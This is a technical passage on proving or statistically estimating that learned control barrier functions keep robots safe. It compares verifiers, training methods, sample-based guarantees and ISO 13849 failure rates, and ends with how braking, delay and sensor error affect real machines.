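This proves the condition for the whole interval without splitting it.

The gradient is harder. By the chain rule, it is a product of one matrix per layer, and the entries of these matrices vary with the state. The verifier has to bound products of two varying quantities, $p$ and $q$, and a product is not linear. A method that McCormick published in 1976 gets round this. If $p$ is at least $p_{\min}$ and $q$ at least $q_{\min}$, then $(p - p_{\min})(q - q_{\min})$ cannot be negative, and rearranging gives

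$$pq \;\ge\; p_{\min}\, q + q_{\min}\, p - p_{\min}\, q_{\min}.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $p$ and $q$. Vertovec and colleagues apply such bounds repeatedly, from the last layer back to the input.

The verifier treats the robot's model similarly. Over each cell, it replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation plus an interval wide enough to contain the error, which it calculates from the second derivatives. It then uses McCormick's bounds to combine the gradient with the model. Because the command enters linearly, the best command always lies at a limit of what the motors can deliver, so the verifier only needs to compare those limits.

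With these bounds, the verifier works through the cells as follows:

1. If $h$ is certainly negative everywhere in the cell, the cell lies outside the protected region and passes.
2. If the cell contains an unsafe state where $h$ is certainly zero or more, the function is invalid, and the verifier stops.
3. If the cell contains only safe states and the lower bound on the condition is zero or more throughout, the cell passes.
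4. If the *upper* bound on the condition is negative at a state that certainly belongs to the protected region, that state is a counterexample, and the verifier stops.
5. In all other cases, the verifier splits the cell in two and examines both halves.

Vertovec and colleagues use triangular cells for two state variables, tetrahedra for three, and the corresponding shapes for more. They split each cell along its longest edge. Boxes are more common, but cutting a box along one axis is less effective because the barrier condition ties several variables together. Most of the splitting happens where $h$ or the left side of the condition is close to zero.

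The cells have to cover the whole range without gaps. Bhave and Khound also proved the condition over boxes, but they drew the boxes at random, so their result remained an estimate. If $h$ is still positive at the edge of the range, the robot could leave the checked states without violating the condition. For a warehouse robot checked up to 4 m/s, something else has to guarantee that it never goes faster.

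*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how engineers can use an existing verifier for control problems instead of programming these checks themselves. The user writes the barrier function, the controller and the model as one program in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and specifies a box of states and an inequality. The verifier bounds the whole expression and splits the box into smaller cells where necessary, processing tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics card. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An unknown result can mean only that time ran out, so it isn't evidence against the barrier function. It doesn't partly prove the function valid either, because the robot could leave the safe set through a single bad cell.

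### Solvers for logical formulas

Before bound propagation, researchers mostly relied on general-purpose solvers. An engineer writes the negation of the barrier condition as a formula, "there is a state in the protected region where no allowed command satisfies the inequality", and the solver searches for such a state. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds.

The equations determine what a solver can prove. For polynomials, the solver Z3 can determine whether any state violates the barrier condition. Robots' equations usually include sines and cosines, for which engineers use dReal. If dReal reports that no violating state exists, the proof is sound. Otherwise, it reports that a violation exists once the formula is loosened by a small tolerance, and the original formula may or may not have one.

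These solvers work with the network's exact formula, which requires far more computation as the network grows. Vertovec and colleagues compared dReal with their own verifier on the same trained networks.

| Neurons per layer | Cells examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635.36 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820.33 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.37 s | timed out |
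| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.68 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | no result given |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,146.84 s | no result given |

The verifier proved the condition over the whole range in all six cases, and was more than 300 times faster than dReal in the two cases that dReal finished. It ran on an ordinary desktop with an Intel i7-6700K processor, 16 GB of memory and an NVIDIA GTX 1060 graphics card, all of which were on sale in 2016. If the system is small enough, the engineers who train a barrier function can therefore also prove that it is valid, and they don't need special equipment to do so.

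These six systems were small, with two to four state variables, and four of them had no control input. The last row is probably a cart that balances a pole, the only system with four variables. It needed over 3 million cells and 36 minutes, although its network was no larger than the one that took 1.66 seconds. The fourth row shows that a large network also adds time, since it has fewer cells than the third but took almost six times as long.

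Part of dReal's disadvantage comes from hardware. Li and colleagues point out that bound propagation runs well on graphics cards, while methods based on logical solvers make little use of them. The comparison also leaves out ReLU, the most common activation function, which has its own exact methods.

### Exact methods for piecewise-linear networks

A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from ReLUs therefore divides the state space into regions with straight edges, and $h$ is linear within each region. Because the gradient is constant in each region, the verifier can calculate it exactly instead of having to bound it.

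The condition is hard to check where the network's pieces meet, because the network has a kink there and no single gradient. Some verifiers assume a value for the derivative at the kink. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) criticises this assumption as lacking rigour and proves an exact condition instead. The robot stays in the protected region if and only if, on every piece that the region's edge, $h = 0$, runs through, the robot's motion at the edge never points towards lower $h$. At a kink, the motion has to pass this test for each of those pieces that meet there.

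An exact method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 also had to examine the combinations of pieces that meet. If five pieces share a corner, they form 31 combinations, but there are at most five pieces to check.

The software of Ren and colleagues finds the relevant pieces by picking one state where $h$ is positive and one where it is negative, then repeatedly halving the line between them until it locates the edge. It then moves from each piece to its neighbours along the edge until no new ones appear. This finds all the relevant pieces only if the edge is connected. On each piece, the software first looks for a state that violates the condition. If it finds none, it uses dReal to confirm that none exists.

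Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on systems with two to six state variables and proved 17 valid and 7 invalid. The 2023 method could verify only five, and gave no answer or ran out of memory on the rest. A definite "invalid" result is useful to a manufacturer, who would otherwise not know whether to retrain the network or give the verifier more time.

Exact verification could take hours, however. A network with 32 neurons for a two-variable system took 3.9 seconds, but for the six-variable system, proving a network with just 20 neurons took 5.5 hours, and showing that one with 24 neurons was invalid took 8.6 hours. None of these systems had a command to choose, so the results apply to a robot with a fixed controller. For a safety filter, the proof must also show that some allowed command is available at every state.

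### Returning counterexamples to training

A counterexample can also improve the next candidate. In *counterexample-guided training*, the verifier returns the state where the condition failed, the training program adds it to the data, and the network trains again. For the balancing machine with the weak motor, the failure of $1 - x^2$ at a lean of 1 would push training towards a smaller region, such as the one $0.64 - x^2$ protects. The process repeats until the verifier finds no counterexample.

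Retraining a network on the failures a verifier finds doesn't weaken the final proof, because the verifier covers every state each time, including those not used in training. If engineers instead retrained the network on failures from a set of test samples and then tested it on the same samples, a pass would be weak evidence that the barrier function is valid.

The loop may never end, though. Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran FOSSIL, a widely used program of this kind, ten times on a linear system with eight state variables. It succeeded eight times, taking 47.7 seconds and about 17 rounds of training and checking on average. On a six-variable system, it succeeded seven times out of ten.

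Relaxing the condition can help the loop finish. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) uses a rule called k-induction for systems that move in discrete steps. The barrier function has to stay within its limit at the next step only if it has done so for the previous $k$ steps, which lets it vary more in between. The method found functions for systems where the ordinary condition had produced none. It built its model from a single recorded run of the system, so its proof depends on how well that model fits. Verification still used a logical solver, and the loop's limits of scale remain, according to the paper.

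### Building the proof into training

Other methods do not need a separate verifier. In the set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, a training penalty of zero proves that the barrier function is valid. One part of the penalty uses bounds on the network's output over all unsafe states, and another uses bounds over all starting states. A third covers the edge of the protected region, which moves whenever the network changes. The program therefore has to enclose the edge again at every training step, by splitting the state space and discarding the parts that cannot contain it.

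On the eight-variable system, the method of Kranzlmüller and colleagues completed the whole training in 1.0 second and succeeded in all ten runs. On the largest system, with nine variables, it took 1.1 seconds. However, FOSSIL was faster on a two-variable system with an exponential term, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for their method.

The networks were tiny, and the larger ones often failed. On a four-variable linear system, a network with a single linear layer always succeeded, while networks with two nonlinear layers of five neurons each succeeded in only 30 to 50 percent of runs, depending on how finely the program enclosed the edge. The single-layer network failed every time on the exponential system, which needed a more flexible network. A designer therefore wants a network just complicated enough for the robot's motion, and has to find that size by trial.

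Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, describe another way to build in validity, which requires only recorded data, not a model. Each record consists of a state, a command and the state one step later. They use the recorded states as the corners of triangles and make the barrier function linear on each triangle, so a ReLU network could also represent it. They choose the function's value at every corner by solving an optimisation problem with the barrier condition as a hard constraint.

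The condition also has to hold between the corners of each triangle, so the proof requires a safety margin of $b \cdot L \cdot c$ at each corner. Here $b$ limits how steep the barrier function is, $c$ is the size of the triangle, and $L$ limits how strongly the next state can depend on the current state and command. With $b = 1$, $L = 1.2$ and triangles 0.1 across, the condition has to hold at each corner with 0.12 to spare. The user has to know $L$ for the guarantee to hold. If $L$ were estimated from data and the estimate were too low, the proof would be wrong.

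Halving the margin requires cells half as wide. A system with two state variables, where the cells are triangles, then needs about four times as many, and a system with twelve variables would need about 4,000 times as many. Strong and colleagues demonstrated the method on two-variable systems.

### How large a system can be

Engineers often object that formal proof does not scale with the number of state variables, and researchers who develop the methods partly agree. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a fast cell-splitting verifier for a related kind of function, one used to prove that a system settles down. It also states that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of variables and that verification can eventually become intractable.

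In their hardest case, Vertovec and colleagues used three million cells in four dimensions, or about 42 divisions along each axis. Dividing a quadrotor's twelve dimensions as finely would take about $3 \times 10^{19}$ cells. At their computer's rate of about 1,400 cells per second, the proof would take around 600 million years, and a computer a million times faster would still need 600 years. Splitting cells only where necessary could eliminate many of them, but it would have to eliminate nearly all of them to make the proof practical.

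There is also a theoretical reason to expect difficulty, since the general verification problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for its worst cases is known. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) showed that going through a ReLU network's linear pieces one by one is "essentially optimal" for several verification problems if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation removes this reason for thinking that much faster methods are impossible, but it does not provide a faster verifier.

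Such results describe the worst networks anyone could construct, and a trained network might be easier to verify. However, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) discusses a proof that the worst cases stay hard even with random noise added to the network's weights, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms. It also finds that proving a property for a whole range of weights is strictly harder than proving it for one fixed network, which is a reason to freeze the network before verifying it.

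The largest systems proved in 2025 and 2026 nevertheless differ enormously in size:

| Work | State variables | Time | Command to choose? | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | 4 | 36 minutes | yes | known, smooth model |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 5.5 hours | no | ReLU network with 20 neurons |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 9 | 1.1 seconds | no | very small network |
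| *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* | 13,659 | 13 minutes | yes | monotone system |

The system with 13,659 variables is a network of oscillators connected like a large electricity grid. Its proof was possible because the system is *monotone*, which means raising any variable or input now never lowers any variable later. Traffic behaves this way, since adding cars to one stretch of road does not reduce the number anywhere else. The proof also requires the unsafe set to be one-sided, so that raising a variable in an unsafe state never makes the state safe.

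Under these conditions, the verifier can check a cell from its corners. In this work, high values mean danger. The top corner, where every variable has its highest value, leads to the highest next state, and the method uses a barrier function that also rises with every variable. If the top corner stays within the limit, so does every other state in the cell, and the cells do not have to be small in every direction. The oscillator network took 13,666 simulator runs, only seven more than it has variables. On a series of population models, FOSSIL solved the two-variable version but did not finish within 12 hours on any version with three or more.

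The low number of runs also depends on using k-induction to look many steps ahead. A road network with 1,000 variables used 50,000 steps. With a single step, even a two-variable traffic example needed 103,000 cells.

The braking robot is monotone. If it starts closer to the person, moving faster or accelerating harder, it will be at least as close and as fast a moment later. Its unsafe set is also one-sided, because moving closer never undoes a collision. A robot that can steer doesn't have a one-sided unsafe set, because it can pass safely to the left or right of a person, and the unsafe positions lie in between. Quadrotors are not monotone either, because tilting further in either direction reduces lift.

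*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* argues that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But embedding usually makes the bounds more pessimistic, and all the systems in the experiments were already monotone. The results show that a proof can be possible even with a large number of variables, but not that anyone can prove a barrier function valid for a flying or walking robot.

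Another way to handle larger systems is to divide them into parts. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) trains a small network for each part and adds the networks' outputs to obtain a barrier function for the whole system. Each part must still be monotone, and the parts must also meet a condition on how strongly they influence one another. A warehouse with many robots is a natural candidate, but robots that steer around each other would again break the monotonicity assumption.

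The limits may matter little to the manufacturer of a wheeled robot. If distance, speed and direction are enough to describe a possible collision, the system has about as many variables as those for which Vertovec and colleagues proved the condition in seconds or minutes. A humanoid with 30 joints has at least 60 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and no general method can prove the condition for nearly that many. Its manufacturer could prove the condition for a simplified model with a few variables, but would then have to show that the real machine follows that model closely enough.

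## Estimating validity from samples when no proof is available

When a full proof isn't feasible, as with a humanoid, the manufacturer can test the barrier condition at thousands of individual states. The conclusions the results support depend on how the engineers chose those states and whether they had used them in training.

### Counting violations in a fresh sample

Suppose the engineers have finished training a barrier function and will not change it. They draw $N$ states at random, independently of one another, and check the barrier condition at each. If the condition fails at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states, the chance that the sample misses every failure is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $N = 13{,}809$, this chance is just under one in a million. If none of the 13,809 states violates the condition, the engineers can therefore claim a violation rate below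 0.1% with confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$. In general, a confidence of $1-\beta$ takes

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

states without a violation.

The violation rate in this claim is the fraction of the sampled range that the barrier function gets wrong. The confidence reflects how unlikely it is that a worse function would have passed through a lucky draw of samples, so "99.9999% confidence" does not mean that the robot is safe 99.9999% of the time. Confidence also takes far fewer samples to improve. Raising it to $1 - 10^{-9}$ takes 20,713 states, while lowering the violation rate to 0.01% takes about 138,000.

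Statistical evidence is attractive mainly because the number of samples required does not depend on the number of state variables. A humanoid therefore needs no more samples than a wheeled robot.

Statisticians call this test the *holdout method*. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives the calculation for samples that contain violations. With one violation, the same claim requires about 16,700 sampled states instead of 13,809. That violation is also a counterexample, so the function is not strictly valid, however low the violation rate.

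Samples can also help distinguish real violations of the condition from failures caused by a verifier's loose bounds. For the simplest vehicle that Bhave and Khound studied, the verifier proved the condition on 35.1% of randomly placed boxes with sides of 0.1, and on 99.6% when the sides were 0.00125. Most of the failures on the larger boxes therefore came from loose bounds. But the condition also failed at about 0.04% of individually sampled points, and tighter bounds could not remove those failures.

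### Reusing the training data

The count of 13,809 is valid only if the engineers fixed the function before anyone drew the sample. Training data do not meet this requirement, because training adjusts the network until the condition holds at those states. A network large enough to memorise 13,809 states could satisfy the condition at all of them and fail almost everywhere else, so passing on those states would not be evidence that the condition holds at others.

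Testing many networks on the same sample also weakens the guarantee, even if the sample is fresh. Suppose the engineers test 1,000 networks and keep one that passes. Each bad network has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of them passes could be as high as one in a thousand. If the engineers list the networks before drawing the sample, they can keep the overall chance to at most one in a million by requiring confidence $1 - 10^{-9}$ for each network. If they look at the failures and retrain, they need a new sample for each new test.

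*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) avoids the problem by splitting its samples into two sets at the start, using one to construct the function and only the other to derive the guarantee. An outside assessor could also keep the second set secret.

The *scenario approach* does give a guarantee from the samples used to construct the function, but only for certain kinds of function. The engineer chooses the function by solving an optimisation problem with one constraint for each sampled state. This problem must be *convex*, which means roughly that a mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. In a convex problem with $d$ adjustable numbers, at most $d$ of the samples determine the solution. The remaining samples then work much like a fresh test. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex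 Dynamical Systems*, a survey of the field, give a sample size that is always sufficient:

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

For a violation rate of 0.1% and confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$, a function with 10 adjustable numbers needs about 48,000 samples, and one with 1,000 needs about 2 million.

Training a whole neural network is not a convex problem. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) therefore train the network in the usual way and then freeze every layer except the last. The output depends linearly on the last layer's weights, so choosing them is a linear program, which a computer can solve even with a million constraints.

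They used such networks to certify that systems with random disturbances would reach a goal before an unsafe state. On a system with five variables, the scenario method took 31 seconds with a million samples, while their cell-based method took almost 32 hours and divided the range into 342,208 cells. On a system with ten variables, the scenario method took 94 seconds and limited the violation rate to 0.013% with confidence $1 - 10^{-9}$. They did not run the cell-based method on that system.

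Unlike the cell-based method, the scenario method does not prove that the conditions hold everywhere. For the ten-variable system, Kong and colleagues report a 99.9994% probability of reaching the goal safely, but this figure holds only if the conditions also hold in the small region the guarantee leaves out. When they tried the networks without adjusting the last layer, in every case at least one sample violated a condition.

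### Correcting the function with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a fresh sample both to test a function and to correct it. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses this method on a learned barrier function, correcting it by shifting the function's output.

For the braking robot, the engineers could draw 999 states, simulate full braking from each, and measure the remaining distance. They subtract this distance from the network's output to find how much the network overestimates. Then they sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th. If it is 0.3 m, they subtract 0.3 m from the network's output everywhere. For a new state drawn in the same way, the chance that the corrected output is still too high is at most 1%.

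The correction makes the protected region smaller, which removes many of the states the network wrongly classified as safe. But it leaves the gradient of $h$ unchanged, so if that gradient points in the wrong direction, the filter will still choose the wrong command.

*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) uses conformal prediction to check barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations, because the bounds that verifiers calculate are often too conservative. It tests the method on point-mass and unicycle models.

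The 1% in the example is an average over all the calibration samples the engineers might have drawn, but a manufacturer calibrates once and may get an unlucky sample. Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, measured how much this matters. They simulated one car following another, with a handwritten barrier function and no advance knowledge of how hard the car in front would brake. The controller estimated this from 10,000 recorded accelerations. They wanted 85% confidence that a given calibration would achieve an 80% chance of staying safe for the next 10 steps.

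The standard method allows for braking up to the 97.8th percentile, which averaged 1.56 m/s². A correction for unlucky samples raises this to the 99.2nd percentile, or 2.10 m/s². In 10,000 trials by Lee and colleagues, each with a new calibration sample, the standard method met the 80% target in 52.23% of trials and the corrected method in 99.97%. The correction reduced the car's permitted acceleration by 0.54 m/s². Allowing for the hardest possible braking, 8 m/s², would have reduced it by a further 5.9 m/s².

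The guarantee is modest, however, because ten steps last only 0.1 seconds, and an 80% chance for each tenth of a second compounds to about 11% over a whole second. It also assumes that the front car's acceleration is drawn independently every hundredth of a second, whereas a braking driver usually keeps braking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover this kind of dependence.

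If the engineers only want a violation rate, the holdout method gives a tighter one. Dietrich and colleagues compared it with conformal prediction over 50 trials, using estimates of the states that an oscillator can reach. With 1,500 samples and the same confidence, the holdout method supported an average violation rate of 2.26% and conformal prediction 2.80%. With 15,000 samples, the rates were 0.73% and 0.84%. They recommend conformal prediction mainly for poor estimates that need adjusting. The engineers must choose its target rate before they count the violations. Dietrich and colleagues found that one earlier paper had set it afterwards, an error that an assessor could look for.

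### Covering the whole range

Samples can provide a proof if the engineers know a limit on how fast the left side of the barrier condition can change between neighbouring states. With a *Lipschitz constant* $L$ as this limit, the values at two states a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $Lr$. If the condition holds at a sampled state with a margin $m$, it also holds everywhere within a distance $m/L$ of that state. The samples prove the condition for the whole range if these neighbourhoods cover it.

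For the balancing machine with the stronger motor, one sample on each side is enough. At a lean of 0.5, the left-hand side of its condition, $1 + 3x - 3x^2$, equals 1.75. Its slope is never steeper than 3 between 0 and 1, so the value can drop by at most 1.5 from there to either end. It is therefore at least 0.25 at every lean from 0 to 1.

This quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Suppose each sample covers a distance of 0.1 in both directions along every axis of a cube with sides of length 1. Covering the cube then takes five points along each axis, or 25 in two dimensions and about 244 million in twelve. A computer could still check that many. But if 0.1 is the straight-line distance, the points must be closer together, because the corners of a small box are farther from its centre than the faces are. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier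 Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) gives the required spacing as $2r/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ dimensions. In twelve dimensions that means 18 points along each axis, or about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ points.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete reduce the number of samples needed by spacing them unevenly. Deep inside the protected region, $h$ can fall a long way before the robot is in danger, so the samples there can be farther apart. They tested a small network on a system with two variables. Even spacing needed 2.1 to 2.8 million samples, depending on how strict a condition they checked. Uneven spacing needed 110,000 to 270,000, which a laptop checked in 6 to 15 seconds.

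As with the triangle method, an estimated Lipschitz constant can undermine the proof. Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating how strongly the next state depends on the current one by taking the largest ratio across many pairs of sampled states. This estimate can be lower than the true limit but never higher, so there may be gaps between the neighbourhoods.

Like cell splitting, covering requires a margin, so it cannot prove that the handwritten function for the braking robot is valid. The method of Strong and colleagues is similarly restricted because it finds only regions where the system moves inward from every point on the edge.

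The methods differ in what the engineers need to know and in what they can claim afterwards:

| Method | What the engineers need | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout test | A function fixed before the test | A limit on the violation rate, with a stated confidence |
| Scenario approach | A convex problem with few adjustable numbers | The same, from the samples used to choose the function |
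| Conformal prediction | The correct answer at each calibration state | A limit on how often the corrected function is wrong |
| Lipschitz covering, on a grid | A true limit on the rate of change | No violations anywhere in the range |

Samari and colleagues also describe combining random samples with a Lipschitz constant, which engineers use to cover the points between samples. The engineers can then claim, with a stated confidence, that there are no violations at all.

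### From sampled states to failures per hour

Machinery safety engineers work with failures per hour. ISO 13849 ties each performance level to a range of dangerous failure rates. If a machine runs for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure, its operator can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/T$. The last column gives the hours needed to show that a machine is below the upper limit of each range.

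| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 million |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |

Three million hours is about 340 years for one robot, or three and a half years for a hundred robots running day and night. Manufacturers do not normally test for that long, so they calculate the rate from data on how often components such as relays and sensors fail and how well the system detects those failures. Unlike a component failure, a mistake in a learned barrier function is present from the first day, and it matters whenever the robot reaches a state where the condition fails. For software, ISO 13849 relies mainly on a disciplined development process, which helps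 little with a function that nobody wrote by hand.

The 0.1% from the holdout test is a share of states, not of operating hours, so it can't be compared directly with these rates. Suppose the braking robot's violations all lie in a thin band next to $h = 0$. The band contains 2% of the states, and the condition fails at 5% of the states in the band, so the overall violation rate is 0.1%. With the same barrier function and test result, a robot might enter the band once a month at a quiet site and ten times an hour at a busy one. If each visit reaches one random state in the band, the robot at the quiet site reaches a violation about once in 20 months, and the robot at the busy site about once every two hours.

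When the task pulls the robot towards a person, a safety filter lets it approach until $h$ is small. The robot can therefore spend long periods at small values of $h$, where violations are most likely. The quadrotor barrier function that did well on random states but poorly at hover had the same problem.

Even a low violation rate per step also makes a violation likely over a long run. A robot that updates its command every 0.05 seconds takes 72,000 steps in an hour. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of an hour without one would be about $e^{-72}$, practically zero. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) avoids this problem for systems that reach a region they never leave, because only the steps before they arrive count. A robot that keeps working all day never reaches such a region,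 but an emergency stop from 4 m/s takes only 40 steps, and the chance of completing it without a violation is $0.999^{40}$, or about 96%.

A violation is neither necessary nor sufficient for an accident. In Bhave and Khound's simulated flights, the barrier condition held at every state near the boundary that the quadrotor visited. But $h$ became negative in some flights because the software held each command for 0.05 seconds, and $h$ could fall too far in that time. In each set of 288 flights, between one and seven entered the safety margin around an obstacle, by up to 25 cm, but none hit the obstacle.

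Simulating the robot from each sampled state tests more directly whether it stays safe. *VertexCBF* (2026) reports a *false-safe rate*, the fraction of states inside the protected region from which a simulated run leaves the safe set. For a four-variable vehicle model, the average rate was between 0.5% and 4.7%, depending on the training method. A barrier function with a very small protected region can score well on this measure, so the paper also reports how many safe states each function leaves out.

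Even complete runs support a claim about deployment only if they resemble deployment. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) assume that the runs they sample are representative of deployment and call this assumption "trivial", though their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety. For a warehouse robot, someone would have to record how often people approach it, from where and how fast, and check that the tests match.

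### Systems that nobody can model

Samari and colleagues defend data-driven guarantees by arguing that accurate models of real systems are often unavailable. Existing models may be too simple to trust or too complex to use. Engineers can fit a model to data, but it is hard to determine how much the fitted model differs from the real system. A proof about an inaccurate model can be less useful than a count of failures on the actual machine. Kong and colleagues similarly present their statistical method as a principled way to check systems with too many variables for a proof, if the user accepts a small chance of violation.

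This argument is hard to apply in practice because the samples must be independent, so engineers have to restart the system in a new random state for each one. Samari and colleagues conclude that the scenario approach and Lipschitz covering are suited mainly to simulators. But a simulator is a model, so the guarantee then applies to the simulated robot. The argument works best for systems that engineers can simulate but cannot describe in equations simple enough for a verifier, such as a foot slipping on loose gravel.

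Some tests on real machines are feasible. At one minute each, 13,809 runs towards a dummy would take about ten days without a break. Samari and colleagues describe methods that need only one recorded run if the system is known to be linear and the commands in the run are varied enough, but few robots that work near people are linear over their whole range.

They also concede that the scenario approach cannot exclude rare but critical violations, and that this may be unacceptable in some safety-critical applications. Whether it is acceptable depends largely on what else would stop the robot. In the earlier warehouse example with a scanner, the limit for the learned function was one dangerous approach every 1,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the function meets this limit takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous approach. The scanner's log would help, since each stop may result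 from a failure of the learned function. Ten robots working around the clock under realistic conditions could finish the test in under two weeks. Without the scanner, the limit was one dangerous approach in 10 million hours, and the same ten robots would need about 340 years.

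## Testing whether the proof applies to the real robot

A proof applies to the model's equations and a count of violations in a simulator applies to the simulator, but the robot in the warehouse may differ from both. If the floor is slippery, the brakes are worn or the sensors are dirty, a valid barrier function can still allow a collision. Engineers can look for each of these faults in tests and logs, and most of the repairs require more space or make the robot slower.

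### Weak braking and fast people

The braking robot's barrier function, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, uses $a = 2$ m/s². Suppose a polished floor limits braking to 1.5 m/s². Stopping from 4 m/s then takes 5.33 m instead of 4 m. The filter still starts full braking only when the robot is 4 m from the person, so the robot hits the person at 2 m/s.

This fault shows clearly in the log. If the model were right, $h$ would stay constant under full braking. On the polished floor it falls at a quarter of the robot's speed, which is 1 m/s at the start of the stop. More generally, the software can record the *residual*, the difference between the state the model predicted and the state the sensors measured one step later. Noise makes the residual vary in both directions, but if it has the same sign every time the robot brakes hard, the model is wrong.

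Ordinary driving may never reveal the problem, because slowing down at 0.5 m/s² doesn't show whether the floor would allow 1.5 m/s². Someone has to make the robot brake as hard as it can, fully loaded, on every surface it will use, and then use the lowest measured deceleration in the barrier function.

A disturbance beyond its stated limit is a different fault, because the robot itself moves exactly as predicted. The claim for the braking robot allowed for a person approaching at up to 1.5 m/s, so on a good floor the robot starts braking 7 m away. Someone running towards it at 3 m/s would reach it 1.2 seconds later, while it is still moving at 1.6 m/s. The log would show the gap closing faster than the robot's speed plus 1.5 m/s. The manufacturer can raise the limit to 3 m/s, so that the robot starts braking 10 m away, or the site operator can keep people from running.

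### Delay and the price of both margins

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) describes how a digital controller measures the state at fixed intervals and holds each command until the next one. Processing the measurement and applying the brakes add further delay. If braking starts 50 milliseconds after the measurement, a robot moving at 4 m/s travels another 0.2 m before it begins to slow.

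Late responses also tend to be too strong. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, point out that the correction can then exceed what the robot can deliver. Engineers can measure the delay by comparing the time stamp of each command with the moment the robot starts to slow down. They should use the longest delay they find, since an average would be too short for about half the emergency stops.

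With a delay $\tau = 0.05$ s and a worst-case deceleration $a_{\min} = 1.5$ m/s², the barrier function becomes

$$h = d - \tau v - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\min}}.$$

At 4 m/s, the robot must now start braking 5.53 m from the person instead of 4 m. In a 20 m aisle with someone standing at the far end, it can drive at full speed for 14.5 m instead of 16 m. If there isn't room for the longer distance, the robot can keep the 4 m braking distance by driving at 3.4 m/s. The full claim, which also allows for a walking person, a longer delay and a sensor error, requires 10.3 m on the polished floor, up from 7.9 m on the good one.

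The new term also gives a cell-splitting verifier the margin it lacked, because full braking now makes $h$ rise at 0.075 m/s in the delay-free equations.

The formula assumes that the robot holds its speed during the delay. This is true at top speed, but a slower robot may still be carrying out an earlier command to accelerate. In the method Kiss and colleagues use, the software calculates the state the robot will be in when a new command takes effect, based on the commands already on their way, and applies the barrier condition to that state. This prediction relies on the model and can be wrong too, so they add a margin for error. They validated the method on an adaptive cruise control example.

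### What the sensors miss

The filter calculates $h$ from measurements, so if the measured distance is 0.1 m too long, $h$ is 0.1 m too high. Errors in speed matter more. At 4 m/s on the polished floor, a speed reading 0.1 m/s too low makes the calculated braking distance 0.27 m too short.

Speed is also harder to measure. Software often calculates it from the change between two positions, which magnifies small errors. If each position is wrong by up to 1 mm and the sensor takes 120 readings a second, the speed can be wrong by 0.24 m/s. *Neural Barriers* (2026) reports noise from this calculation on a 38-gram drone, even though motion-capture cameras tracked it 120 times a second.

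The usual fix is to subtract the largest possible error from $h$, but for cameras that error may be unknown. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes one method that bounds the error of a learned vision system. The bound holds with high probability, and only for scenes close to the training data.

*CBF-RL* (2025) describes noisy state estimates as an obstacle to using safety filters on real humanoids. It instead uses the barrier function while training the walking controller, which learns to avoid obstacles. The trained robot can then walk without a filter, but nothing on board checks the barrier condition, so a proof about the filter no longer applies.

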